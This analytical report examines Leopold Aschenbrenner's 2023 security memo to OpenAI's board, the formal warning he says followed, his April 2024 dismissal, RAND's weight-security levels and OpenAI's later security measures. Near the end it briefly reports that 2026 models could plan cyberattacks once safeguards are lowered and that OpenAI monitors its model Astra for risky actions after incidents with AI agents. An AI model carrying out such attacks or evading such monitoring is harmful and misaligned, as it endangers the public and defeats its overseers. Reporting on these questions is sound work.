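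Aschenbrenner may have partly followed the chain of command, since Sutskever was both a director and one of the heads of his team, but no public evidence shows whether Sutskever received the memo. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a written rule in 2023 about employees contacting directors. A formal warning would be much easier to justify if Aschenbrenner had broken such a rule.

A company can reasonably ask employees to start with their managers and still let them go to the board when the managers are the problem. On 4 June 2024, the day the interview came out, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for "a verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns about risk with a company's board, regulators and an independent body. Thezvi reprints the letter in full. The request suggests that they thought no satisfactory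 process existed. The six signatories who withheld their names were all from OpenAI, and four still worked there.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit. He thought the laboratories had tolerated a lot of public worrying about AI on the understanding that nobody would break trust by sharing their secrets. That is a serious argument against employees publishing confidential material, or sending it to outsiders, on their own judgment, but a much weaker one against telling directors, who oversee the company and are supposed to know about its problems.

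Based on what is public, the chain-of-command objection could justify telling Aschenbrenner to copy in the head of security next time or to be more careful with the document. It is a poor justification for formally warning an employee who had already raised the matter with management. The warning was suppression if OpenAI gave it because the directors had learned something leadership didn't want them to know, but it may have been ordinary, perhaps heavy-handed, discipline if it was for his manner or careless handling of the document.

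### How a board can be kept in the dark without a lie

*Organizational Silence* (2000), by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, sets out a theory of how employees learn to keep bad news to themselves. It starts with managers, many of whom dislike criticism, particularly from people below them. Some also believe that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company. Such managers give staff few ways to send criticism upwards and respond badly to any they receive. Employees see this, talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers then hear few complaints and assume all is well, which seems to confirm their original beliefs.

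A small penalty for reporting a problem can make a board much less likely to hear about it. If ten employees know about the same flaw and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that the board hears about it is over 97%. If a colleague then receives a formal warning for writing to the directors, and each person's chance of reporting falls to 3%, the board's chance of hearing about the flaw drops to about 26%. In practice it may be even lower, because coworkers influence one another and the same story can frighten all ten.

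This can happen without anyone lying. A director may ask the chief executive whether staff have security concerns, and the chief executive may truthfully answer that none have reached him, because nobody asked the engineers who know better. An outsider who later reads the minutes will see that the board asked a sensible question and received an honest answer.

A more recent study, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), found that speaking up and holding back are not simply opposites. Speaking up depends more on whether people think they have influence, and holding back depends more on whether they feel safe. The same employees can therefore argue freely about research and keep quiet about the subject that got a colleague into trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that debates about safety and research take place there every day and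 are "often spirited and highly critical" (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). That may well be true, but it would not show that employees feel safe taking bad news to the board.

It is unclear how much of this applied at OpenAI in 2023. The memo reached the directors, who seem to have acted on it. The warning could have silenced other employees only if they knew about it, and Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether they did at the time. It did not silence him, since he told Patel that he kept raising security and also pressed leadership on other matters.

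The better evidence of fear is from 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They had an obvious interest in this view. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* makes a related argument that does not depend on who was right. A company that had fired people in retaliation would have a strong incentive to deny it, so the remaining staff can't learn much from its denial. They may decide to stay quiet even if the company had good reasons that it can't discuss. The same would be true of a formal warning whose grounds only HR and one employee have seen.

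### What OpenAI has said about the formal warning

In its known public statements, OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied giving Aschenbrenner a formal warning. The company did not respond to a request for comment when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his account in June 2024. Neither its statement to Business Insider that month nor Bourgeois's to the Times in July addressed whether HR had disciplined him for the way he raised his concerns, or whether anyone had called his worries racist. In Goldman's summary, the company also disagreed with him about the circumstances of his departure. That is broader than the wording the Times printed, but it doesn't mention the warning either.

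The evidence for the memo is much better than the evidence for the warning. OpenAI acknowledges that he raised concerns about security, and three people gave Reuters the memo's title. The only evidence for the warning, and for what the HR person told him, is his own account. That account is specific, and he gave it publicly when OpenAI could easily have contradicted him. But a company's silence about a personnel matter is weak evidence. OpenAI said in 2026 that it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and lawyers commonly advise employers not to argue in public with people they have dismissed.

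Privacy is a less convincing reason once Aschenbrenner has described the warning himself in a widely heard interview. OpenAI could have denied that it disciplined him for going to the board without revealing anything else about him. It said more than that about the dismissal, denying that his concerns were the cause. Its October 2026 statement repeated that denial in general terms: "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." That sentence covers only firing, so it could be true even if OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner exactly the warning he describes.

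## Whether OpenAI's security was as weak as the memo said

OpenAI had a better case for warning Aschenbrenner if his memo was alarmist than if it was right. His claim that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's model weights or key secrets is easier to check than his judgment that its security was "egregiously insufficient". That judgment depends on what OpenAI could reasonably have managed in 2023, and the standard most people in the field now use wasn't published until 2024.

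### RAND's five security levels

That standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

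| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Good commercial security products, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, encryption, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
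| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Protections built into hardware, staff integrity tests, four layers |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. A company cannot make up for a weak spot by spending more elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in.

Level 4 security is meant to stop operations that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while level 5 is meant to stop the few operations those states care about most. RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state, and a company that sells a chatbot has to be on the internet. Reaching level 5 would mean rethinking how companies build data centres and developing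 equipment that did not yet exist, probably with help from national security agencies, and some of the work might take years.

In 2023, OpenAI's security was almost certainly as weak as Aschenbrenner's memo said, at least against a state that made OpenAI a top priority. The same was true of its competitors. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the most secure AI laboratory, admitted to being at the lowest level of a similar scale.

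RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder the states with the most resources. OpenAI could have met Aschenbrenner's standard with measures a rich company could easily take if the first group is right, but could not have met it at any level of spending if the second is.

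How hard China was trying also matters. Aschenbrenner thought that Beijing had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and so was not making its most extreme efforts. He believed private companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage, but that the AI laboratories were far from doing so. Defense against ordinary espionage is a fairer test of OpenAI in 2023 than level 5, and the word "egregiously" in his complaint makes much sense only by that standard.

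RAND did not score individual companies. The best later estimate comes from Thiergart (2025), a May talk titled *Security*. She co-leads a group of about forty people who want American AI companies to be able to reach level 5 within three years. She thought most leading developers were just finishing level 2 and getting solidly to level 3, a few might have started on level 4, and some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's level 2 rules out.

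Thiergart was giving her own estimate and did not name OpenAI. Her work also gives her a reason to stress how much the companies still have to improve. But if OpenAI was typical in 2025, it was probably no better than level 2 when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo. Level 5 remained a distant goal even in 2026, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of its requirements.

### What William Saunders told the Senate

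The best evidence about OpenAI in particular comes from William Saunders, who worked on its technical staff for three years and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) describes "long periods of time where there were vulnerabilities" in the company's defences. Saunders said that he or hundreds of other engineers could have used them to bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

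Saunders said that engineers could have got round OpenAI's access controls, not that the company let hundreds of people download GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had got round the controls, or that an outsider could have. He gave no dates for the "long periods", although at least one of them must have come after OpenAI had trained GPT-4. His account is therefore consistent with 2023 but not limited to that year.

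Saunders's testimony is about insiders and the memo was about foreign actors, but a foreign intelligence service can exploit insiders' access. If any of several hundred engineers can reach the weights, it can recruit one of them, or break into one engineer's laptop and pose as its owner, without defeating the company's outer defences. This is one reason RAND calls for protection against insiders from level 3 upwards. If he is right, OpenAI spent long periods below level 3, and therefore below level 4, where protection against most state operations begins.

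RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger but disagreed about how to address it. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impracticable. OpenAI could therefore have found respectable experts to defend giving many engineers access, but it would have had much more trouble finding one to defend flaws that let those engineers bypass the controls. The size of the files offered some protection, since GPT-4's weights probably took up terabytes and someone might have noticed a transfer that large.

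Saunders was not a neutral witness. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own, and he wanted Congress to regulate the industry. He uses "we" when describing the superalignment team's work, which suggests that he belonged to it. If so, he and Aschenbrenner were teammates and may have formed their views of the company's security together. Still, he made a specific claim about something he was in a position to see, and he made it to Congress, where knowingly lying is a crime.

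### The secrets were easier to steal than the weights

Saunders's example was the theft of a model, but Aschenbrenner was more worried about algorithmic secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that these secrets were barely protected. Thousands of people across the American laboratories had access to the most important ones, he says, with hardly any background checks or barriers between teams. He adds that companies kept the material on easily hackable online services, researchers talked about it at parties in San Francisco, and anyone could look through the office windows.

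Aschenbrenner writes about the laboratories in general and gives no dates or examples from inside OpenAI, so much of what he says can't be checked. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. The complaint about online services has better support. Reuters's sources later said that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, and the hacker of early 2023 got into the company's Slack.

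RAND puts many professional hackers who work alone at level 2, near the bottom of its scale. The hacker who got into the staff forum may have been one of them, which would fit what the executives believed about him. Even if he was, the breach doesn't prove that the company's security was below level 2, because a level 2 system should stop most but not all such attempts.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that secrets of this kind are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its research ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation without meaning to. The researchers found 44 ways to obtain such ideas, and the experts they consulted rated those that rely on people, such as loose talk, as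 highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give a figure for the value of such ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, in one year and eight times in two. Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year is close, at ten times in two years. However, both figures may rest on the same research, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

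Aschenbrenner thought AI laboratories could protect their secrets better. He points out that quantitative trading firms mostly keep theirs, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the full details of any one breakthrough, and that a company could vet and watch them closely. His strongest argument for calling OpenAI's security egregious is that other private firms with valuable secrets were already doing much of what he wanted.

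The measures would probably slow research, because researchers couldn't discuss their work with colleagues on other teams. Aschenbrenner replies that America would be better off if every laboratory accepted a 10% slowdown and the country kept its lead than if none did and China stole everything. But he concedes that one laboratory acting alone might fall behind its competitors. His argument is therefore a good one for government rules that bind every company, but a weaker criticism of OpenAI's managers, who in 2023 would have had to accept the slowdown while their rivals did not.

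### What OpenAI said in its defence

Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times, in the text carried by The Star, that the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". He said it was "on a journey" to understand the risks and become more resilient. Knight knew far more about OpenAI's defences than Aschenbrenner or Saunders did, including which attacks had failed. But he described only how long the company had been working on security, not which attackers it could keep out. No sensible head of security would tell a newspaper that, so it is unfair to read much into the omission.

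OpenAI also published two posts on the subject, both after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024), the company called for "an evolution in infrastructure security" and proposed six measures to complement existing ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI was particularly concerned with protecting model weights and said that hackers were already targeting AI models. Within weeks of dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI was publicly expressing a view similar to his about the security future systems would need.

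The second post, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), came out on 5 June, the day after his interview and essays. It gives what the company calls "high-level details" of how it protected its research supercomputers. McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, welcomed it as a rare glimpse. OpenAI had presumably written most of the post before the interview. It is reasonable evidence that by mid-2024 the company had a serious design for protecting its models, but it doesn't show how much of that design existed a year earlier. The flaws Saunders described could also have existed alongside a good design, since access controls often fail because of how people set them up.

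The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its AI, which also counts in the company's favour. The barrier between the staff forum and those systems may have held, although he may never have tried to cross it. The lack of any known Chinese theft is less reassuring, because RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. That delay also makes it hard to judge Aschenbrenner's prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

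### How harmful would a theft have been?

OpenAI could also answer that its security was good enough for what it had to protect. In mid-2024, Anthropic's Daniela Amodei thought that stealing her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful. She said it might speed something up for a bad actor later, but called that "really speculative".

Aschenbrenner largely agreed about the models of the day, but he wanted companies to start early because defences against a state take years to build. In the same Times article, Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, argued more generally that even unlikely disasters should be taken seriously if they would be bad enough.

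Amodei's view was soon out of date. Three months later, Saunders told the Senate that OpenAI's new model, o1, was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. By May 2025, according to Thiergart, somebody had used its successor, o3, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

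Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a significant number of OpenAI research projects involving cyber work and the company's new model, Astra, remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. By then, there was growing evidence that the leading laboratories' models could plan and carry out cyberattacks, especially with their safeguards lowered. Anyone who steals a model's weights can lower its safeguards as far as they like, so a stolen 2026 model could be more dangerous than the version customers use.

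In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman expects AI-powered attackers to find longstanding flaws in many systems soon, but he thinks AI will also help defenders find and fix those flaws and may end up favouring defenders. This depends on defenders fixing the flaws before attackers exploit them, and a hospital with an old computer system is unlikely to move as fast as a hostile intelligence service.

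Amodei's view still seems right about the models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, and the theft of OpenAI's weights then would probably have done the public only modest harm. But his view is wrong about the models of 2026. Aschenbrenner expected this change, though he thought the decisive systems would arrive around 2027, and it came soon enough to support his case for starting early. The lost methods could still have helped a rival build the next model, even if the existing one was harmless.

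### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first visible changes were to its board. By July 2024, The Star reports, the board included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He also sat on the new Safety and Security Committee. An outside director with that background could question management about foreign hackers as few others could. If a memo like Aschenbrenner's reached him, he could also judge whether it was alarmist.

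The Financial Times described more practical changes in July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises the report, OpenAI had started vetting staff more thoroughly and using fingerprint checks for sensitive areas. It blocked its internal systems from the internet by default and isolated some completely. It had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly of the software company Palantir, as chief information security officer. Under a practice known as "tenting", only people cleared for a project could see its code and data or talk about it. Staff found this hard at first, and one person told the newspaper, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing".

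OpenAI was already using tenting by 2024, while it developed o1, then codenamed Strawberry. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says that employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who had clearance. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner said that the labs had basically no barriers between teams. His remark was therefore either out of date or too sweeping, at least for OpenAI's most important project.

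OpenAI's later tightening of security doesn't show whether the memo was right, because a company with adequate security in 2023 would probably have tightened it too. By 2025 OpenAI's models were more capable, its investors valued it at about $300 billion, and American officials were warning of Chinese industrial espionage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* dates the effort to 2024 and says that it sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output, which would not have required breaking into OpenAI.

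OpenAI attributes its tighter security to a growing threat. It told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular breach and was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The company similarly wrote in *Security on the path to AGI* that its responsibility to strengthen security grew as its models advanced. In February of that year, OpenAI (2025) said it had invested significantly in protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. OpenAI would naturally prefer this explanation to one in which it had neglected security, but the timing of the changes supports the company's explanation reasonably well.

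By 2026 OpenAI was also guarding against its own models. After that summer's incidents with AI agents, it told reporters it was monitoring Astra for risky actions during training and testing, according to a press report on *OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Few people at a company running GPT-4 in 2023 would have thought such monitoring urgent, and its absence then was not a failing.

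The later measures show roughly what OpenAI lacked in 2023. If it introduced fingerprint checks and blocked internet access by default only in 2024 or 2025, Aschenbrenner wrote his memo at a company without them. That fits Saunders's testimony and makes the memo's factual claim more believable. Whether the gaps were egregious depends on how easily OpenAI could have closed them at the time, and the complaints about tenting suggest that at least one of the remedies was burdensome.

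## The board crisis of November 2023 and the dismissal of April 2024

Aschenbrenner has not said which month in 2023 he sent the security memo to board members. If he sent it before mid-November, most of its possible recipients had left the board by the time OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. OpenAI and the press confirm the main dates, but he is the only source for much of the rest.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
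|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the superalignment team and its four-year goal | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| About September 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the preparedness document and sends it to three outside researchers | Claimed by Aschenbrenner |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| 20 November 2023 | Employees circulate a letter calling for his return | Independently reported |
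| 20 November 2023 | Aschenbrenner does not sign it | Claimed by Aschenbrenner |
| 29 November 2023 | Altman is officially back as chief executive, with a new board | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Winter of 2023–24 | OpenAI promotes Aschenbrenner | Claimed by Aschenbrenner |
| 8 March 2024 | An outside review ends and Altman rejoins the board | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Around early April 2024 | OpenAI investigates | Independently reported; the details claimed by Aschenbrenner |
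| By 12 April 2024 | OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking | Independently reported; in 2024 OpenAI publicly confirmed only that Aschenbrenner had left |
| After the dismissal | Aschenbrenner refuses to sign an agreement in return for equity | Claimed by Aschenbrenner |

### The crisis and the letter

On 17 November 2023, the board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, Fortune (2023) reports. Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, quit the company in protest. Fortune (2023) lists the four remaining directors as Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also held a post at RAND.

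Nothing made public so far connects Altman's removal with Aschenbrenner's memo. Sutskever had written the board a separate memo, and at the 2026 trial he confirmed that he had accused Altman in it of pitting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). McCauley testified that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman, Courthouse News reports.

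By Monday morning, employees were circulating a letter in which they threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Most of the staff signed it, including Sutskever, who testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was pressured to sign the letter but did not. He thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much of the employees' trust. But he objected that the letter didn't call for an independent board, which he considers basic to corporate governance. That objection is not quite fair, since the letter's published text asked for two new independent directors. He may have meant that two were not enough, or that directors appointed to bring Altman back would hardly be independent of him.

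Patel suggested that Aschenbrenner was one of about eight people who held out, and Aschenbrenner replied only that there weren't many. The true number was probably higher, since Thezvi mentions 95% support, which would leave nearly forty holdouts at a company of roughly 770 people. Aschenbrenner thinks the most senior holdouts were Leike and the researcher Andrej Karpathy, both of whom had left by the following May.

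Thezvi suspects that OpenAI froze out the people who didn't sign. It may have, but they also had more reason than most to leave by choice, and Sutskever left even though he had signed.

### The outside review

Altman officially returned on 29 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw a review of the crisis. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

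WilmerHale's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that they concluded the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor told reporters that the directors' concerns had not been about product safety and security, according to OODA Loop (2024). He was most likely talking about ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, and it is unclear whether he also meant the theft of company secrets. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

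Gerut (2024) reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* on 8 March that Altman was a director again. Of the six directors in early November, only he and D'Angelo now had seats. If Aschenbrenner sent his memo before the crisis and D'Angelo did not receive it, none of the outside directors he had warned was still on the board when OpenAI investigated him a month later.

### The lawyer's interview and the search

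Patel and Aschenbrenner probably recorded their conversation in late May, since Patel calls the mid-May departures of Sutskever and Leike "the news of last week". Aschenbrenner says the investigation reached him "a bit over a month ago", which would be the first half of April. The press reported his dismissal by 12 April, so OpenAI probably dismissed him within days of the investigation reaching him, or a couple of weeks at most.

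Aschenbrenner says somebody pulled him aside to talk with a lawyer, and the conversation quickly turned adversarial. By his account, the lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the November crisis. OpenAI then talked to a couple of his colleagues and told him he was fired. By then the company had found what it called the leak by searching all his digital files from his time there.

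Some of these questions could belong in an ordinary leak investigation. Plenty of inside information had reached the press during the crisis, so OpenAI had reason to ask what employees were doing then. The question about a whole team's loyalty is harder to explain that way. If the lawyer did ask it, somebody at OpenAI probably saw the superalignment team as a rival faction.

But Aschenbrenner's list of questions can't be complete. He says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he did not at first remember who had received the preparedness document, so somebody must have asked him about it before the dismissal. The omission makes the interview sound more like a political interrogation than it may have been.

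It is also unclear why OpenAI searched his files. By his account, the company discovered the leak only during the search, so that leak can't have prompted it. OpenAI may have been looking for the source of a different leak. Futurism reports that the company had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January 2024, after months of leaks. Or it may have been looking for grounds to dismiss Aschenbrenner, which is how Transformer says his story sounds. His account to Patel is consistent with either explanation.

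### The preparedness document

Aschenbrenner says the preparedness document covered the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He says he spent a day writing it a couple of months after the company announced the superalignment team, which would be about September 2023. He shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account with three outside researchers, whom he doesn't name, and asked for their feedback. He says such sharing was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time and happened constantly.

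Before sharing the document, Aschenbrenner checked it for sensitive information and removed a reference to a future cluster (a very large group of chips for training models). He left in a link to internal slides, but people outside the company could not open it. These precautions support his claim that he was trying to be careful, but they also show that the original contained confidential information and that he decided for himself how much to remove.

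When he pressed OpenAI to say what was still confidential, he says, it pointed to a line about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". He thought the dates were harmless because OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon and Altman said that sort of thing in public all the time. The dates do nearly match, since four years from July 2023 is July 2027. (Transformer traces the four-year goal to a preparedness document of OpenAI's own, but it comes from the superalignment announcement.)

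However, the two statements differ. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the "core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", as quoted by Hindustan Times. That is a research deadline, and a company may well want a solution ready long before it expects to need one. If Aschenbrenner's line described OpenAI's own plans, readers could learn from it roughly when the company expected AGI. They could have guessed this from the deadline, but confirmation from an employee is stronger evidence. Thezvi therefore goes too far in calling the line the team's official public mission. If Aschenbrenner was only giving his own forecast, the line revealed no company secret.

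The end of the line may have bothered OpenAI more than the dates. It could mean that the company was planning for AGI within a few years but had set no deadlines for being ready. The July announcement had not revealed that. In that case, OpenAI could have objected because the line was confidential or because it embarrassed a company that said it took the risks seriously. But Aschenbrenner may have meant something more ordinary, for example that OpenAI should tie its preparations to what its models could do instead of to the calendar. Transformer and thezvi both omit these words from their accounts, and without the document it is impossible to say which reading is right.

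Even on the reading least favourable to Aschenbrenner, the leak was small. Three researchers learned something about OpenAI's planning dates, and nothing he describes sharing would have helped anyone build a model.

### The other allegations

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's main charge was the leak, but that it "threw in" a couple of others, including that he had been unforthcoming during the investigation. He told Patel that at first he remembered discussing the ideas with some outside researchers but not who had received the document, because it was more than six months old and had seemed so unimportant. His explanation is believable, and he would have gained little by lying about a Google Doc whose recipients OpenAI could look up. But many employers treat evasiveness in an investigation as misconduct in itself, so the charge may have mattered more than he suggests.

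Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also complained that he was engaging on policy in a way it didn't like. It cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project, and a private message he had written to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. He says he was discussing this view with lots of people in the field at the time, and that OpenAI's norms allowed it.

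Aschenbrenner has since spoken to a few dozen former colleagues, and he says they all thought the allegations were insane. Thezvi writes that these colleagues confirmed such discussions were normal, which is more than Aschenbrenner claimed. The colleagues had presumably heard only his side. A written policy from 2023 on what staff could discuss with outsiders would be better evidence, but none has become public.

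Some former colleagues do accuse him of being careless with information on a different occasion. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he had casually told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) OpenAI had. Two of them said they had overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied through spokespeople that this happened, and Goldman writes that it had nothing to do with the dismissal. If it happened, he disclosed much the same kind of information as he says he removed from the preparedness document.

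Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also told him that it was dismissing him instead of warning him because he had already received a formal warning over the security memo. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure.

### The report in The Information, and Pavel Izmailov

The Information broke the story, reporting that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaking. The article describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, and the firings as among the first staffing changes to surface since Altman resumed his board seat in March. The timing is weak evidence that Altman was retaliating, though readers could easily take it that way. He had been running the company again since November, and a chief executive doesn't need a board seat to dismiss a researcher.

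Hemmadi (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, covered the story on 12 April. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, also citing The Information, adds that the firings followed an internal investigation. This supports Aschenbrenner's account that an investigation took place, but not his description of how OpenAI conducted it.

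Gizmodo later wrote, citing The Information, that both men had allegedly leaked to journalists. That is probably a mistake, since The Information reported that it wasn't clear what they had leaked, and Aschenbrenner says OpenAI accused him of leaking to three researchers. The difference matters because an employee who briefs a reporter expects the information to become public, while one who asks a researcher for comments usually does not.

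Much less is known about Izmailov, the other researcher. He says on his website that he worked on the superalignment team under Jeff Wu, Leike and Sutskever, and then on reasoning in language models. He and Aschenbrenner were both co-authors on the team's first paper, in December 2023. He later arranged to join New York University as an assistant professor from autumn 2025. He does not seem to have given a public account of his dismissal, and OpenAI has not said what it thinks he leaked.

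Izmailov's case could help explain Aschenbrenner's, because there is no report that Izmailov complained to the board about security. If OpenAI dismissed him for leaking something as minor as the preparedness document, it was apparently being strict with everyone, and Aschenbrenner might have lost his job even if he had never written the memo. But if Izmailov leaked something much more serious, or OpenAI dismissed him for another reason, the comparison is of little use.

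### The promotion and the equity

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him. He recalls Sutskever supporting the promotion by saying something like "Leopold's amazing. We're lucky to have him." OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, the company did not consider him a poor researcher.

The promotion probably came after the formal warning, although Aschenbrenner dates neither precisely. If so, OpenAI did not see the warning as a reason to hold him back in early 2024, so it is somewhat surprising that the same warning led the company to fire him over a minor leak that April. Perhaps different people made the two decisions, or perhaps a second offence made the first look worse.

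Aschenbrenner objects to how OpenAI dismissed him and the reasons it gave, but he does not claim that it had to keep him. He had pressed its leaders to keep their public commitments and had asked whether building AI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with the company's mission. He told Patel that they could reasonably have said they no longer trusted him to toe the company line and parted with him amicably.

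Aschenbrenner says he turned down close to a million dollars in equity because "freedom is priceless". He acknowledged to Patel that requiring an employee to sign an agreement might be more acceptable for severance than for shares the employee has already earned.

Thezvi suspects that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before his first shares were due to vest to gain leverage over him. But OpenAI's exit agreements at the time also put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to sign, so it would have had much the same leverage after his shares vested.

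## The rival explanations made public in mid-2024

On 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had made it very explicit that the security memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the company told him the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". On 4 July, the Times printed a reply from Bourgeois, OpenAI's spokeswoman. In the text carried by The Star, she said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

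OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that he raised concerns about security, and he accepts that leaking was the company's main charge against him. He doesn't claim that OpenAI fired him for the memo alone. The two sides disagree about whether the memo, or the warning he got for sharing it, led OpenAI to fire him rather than give him a smaller penalty.

### What exactly does he say OpenAI told him?

Aschenbrenner described the memo's role in his dismissal to Patel in slightly different ways over about seven minutes. At first he said the memo was the reason. Patel asked whether he meant sharing it with the board, and he answered, "The warning I'd gotten for the security memo." Later he said OpenAI had told him he "wouldn't have been fired if not for the security memo". When Patel asked about this too, he again said the reason was the warning.

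If the memo itself was the reason, OpenAI punished Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for something he had told the directors in 2023. If the reason was the warning, OpenAI was following the common practice of punishing a second offence more severely than a first. He gave the warning as the reason both times Patel asked him to clarify, so that is probably what he meant. The quoted words may not be OpenAI's exact words, because he was speaking from memory and an editor prepared the transcript.

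Aschenbrenner called the memo "a major reason" for his dismissal, but other writers have made the claim weaker or stronger. Transformer says OpenAI told him the episode was a contributing factor, which could mean that the company would have fired him anyway. Goldman writes that he considered the memo the real reason, which would make the leak a pretext. The Times reports that he called the dismissal politically motivated, which sounds more like a complaint about the November crisis.

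### How a warning becomes a dismissal

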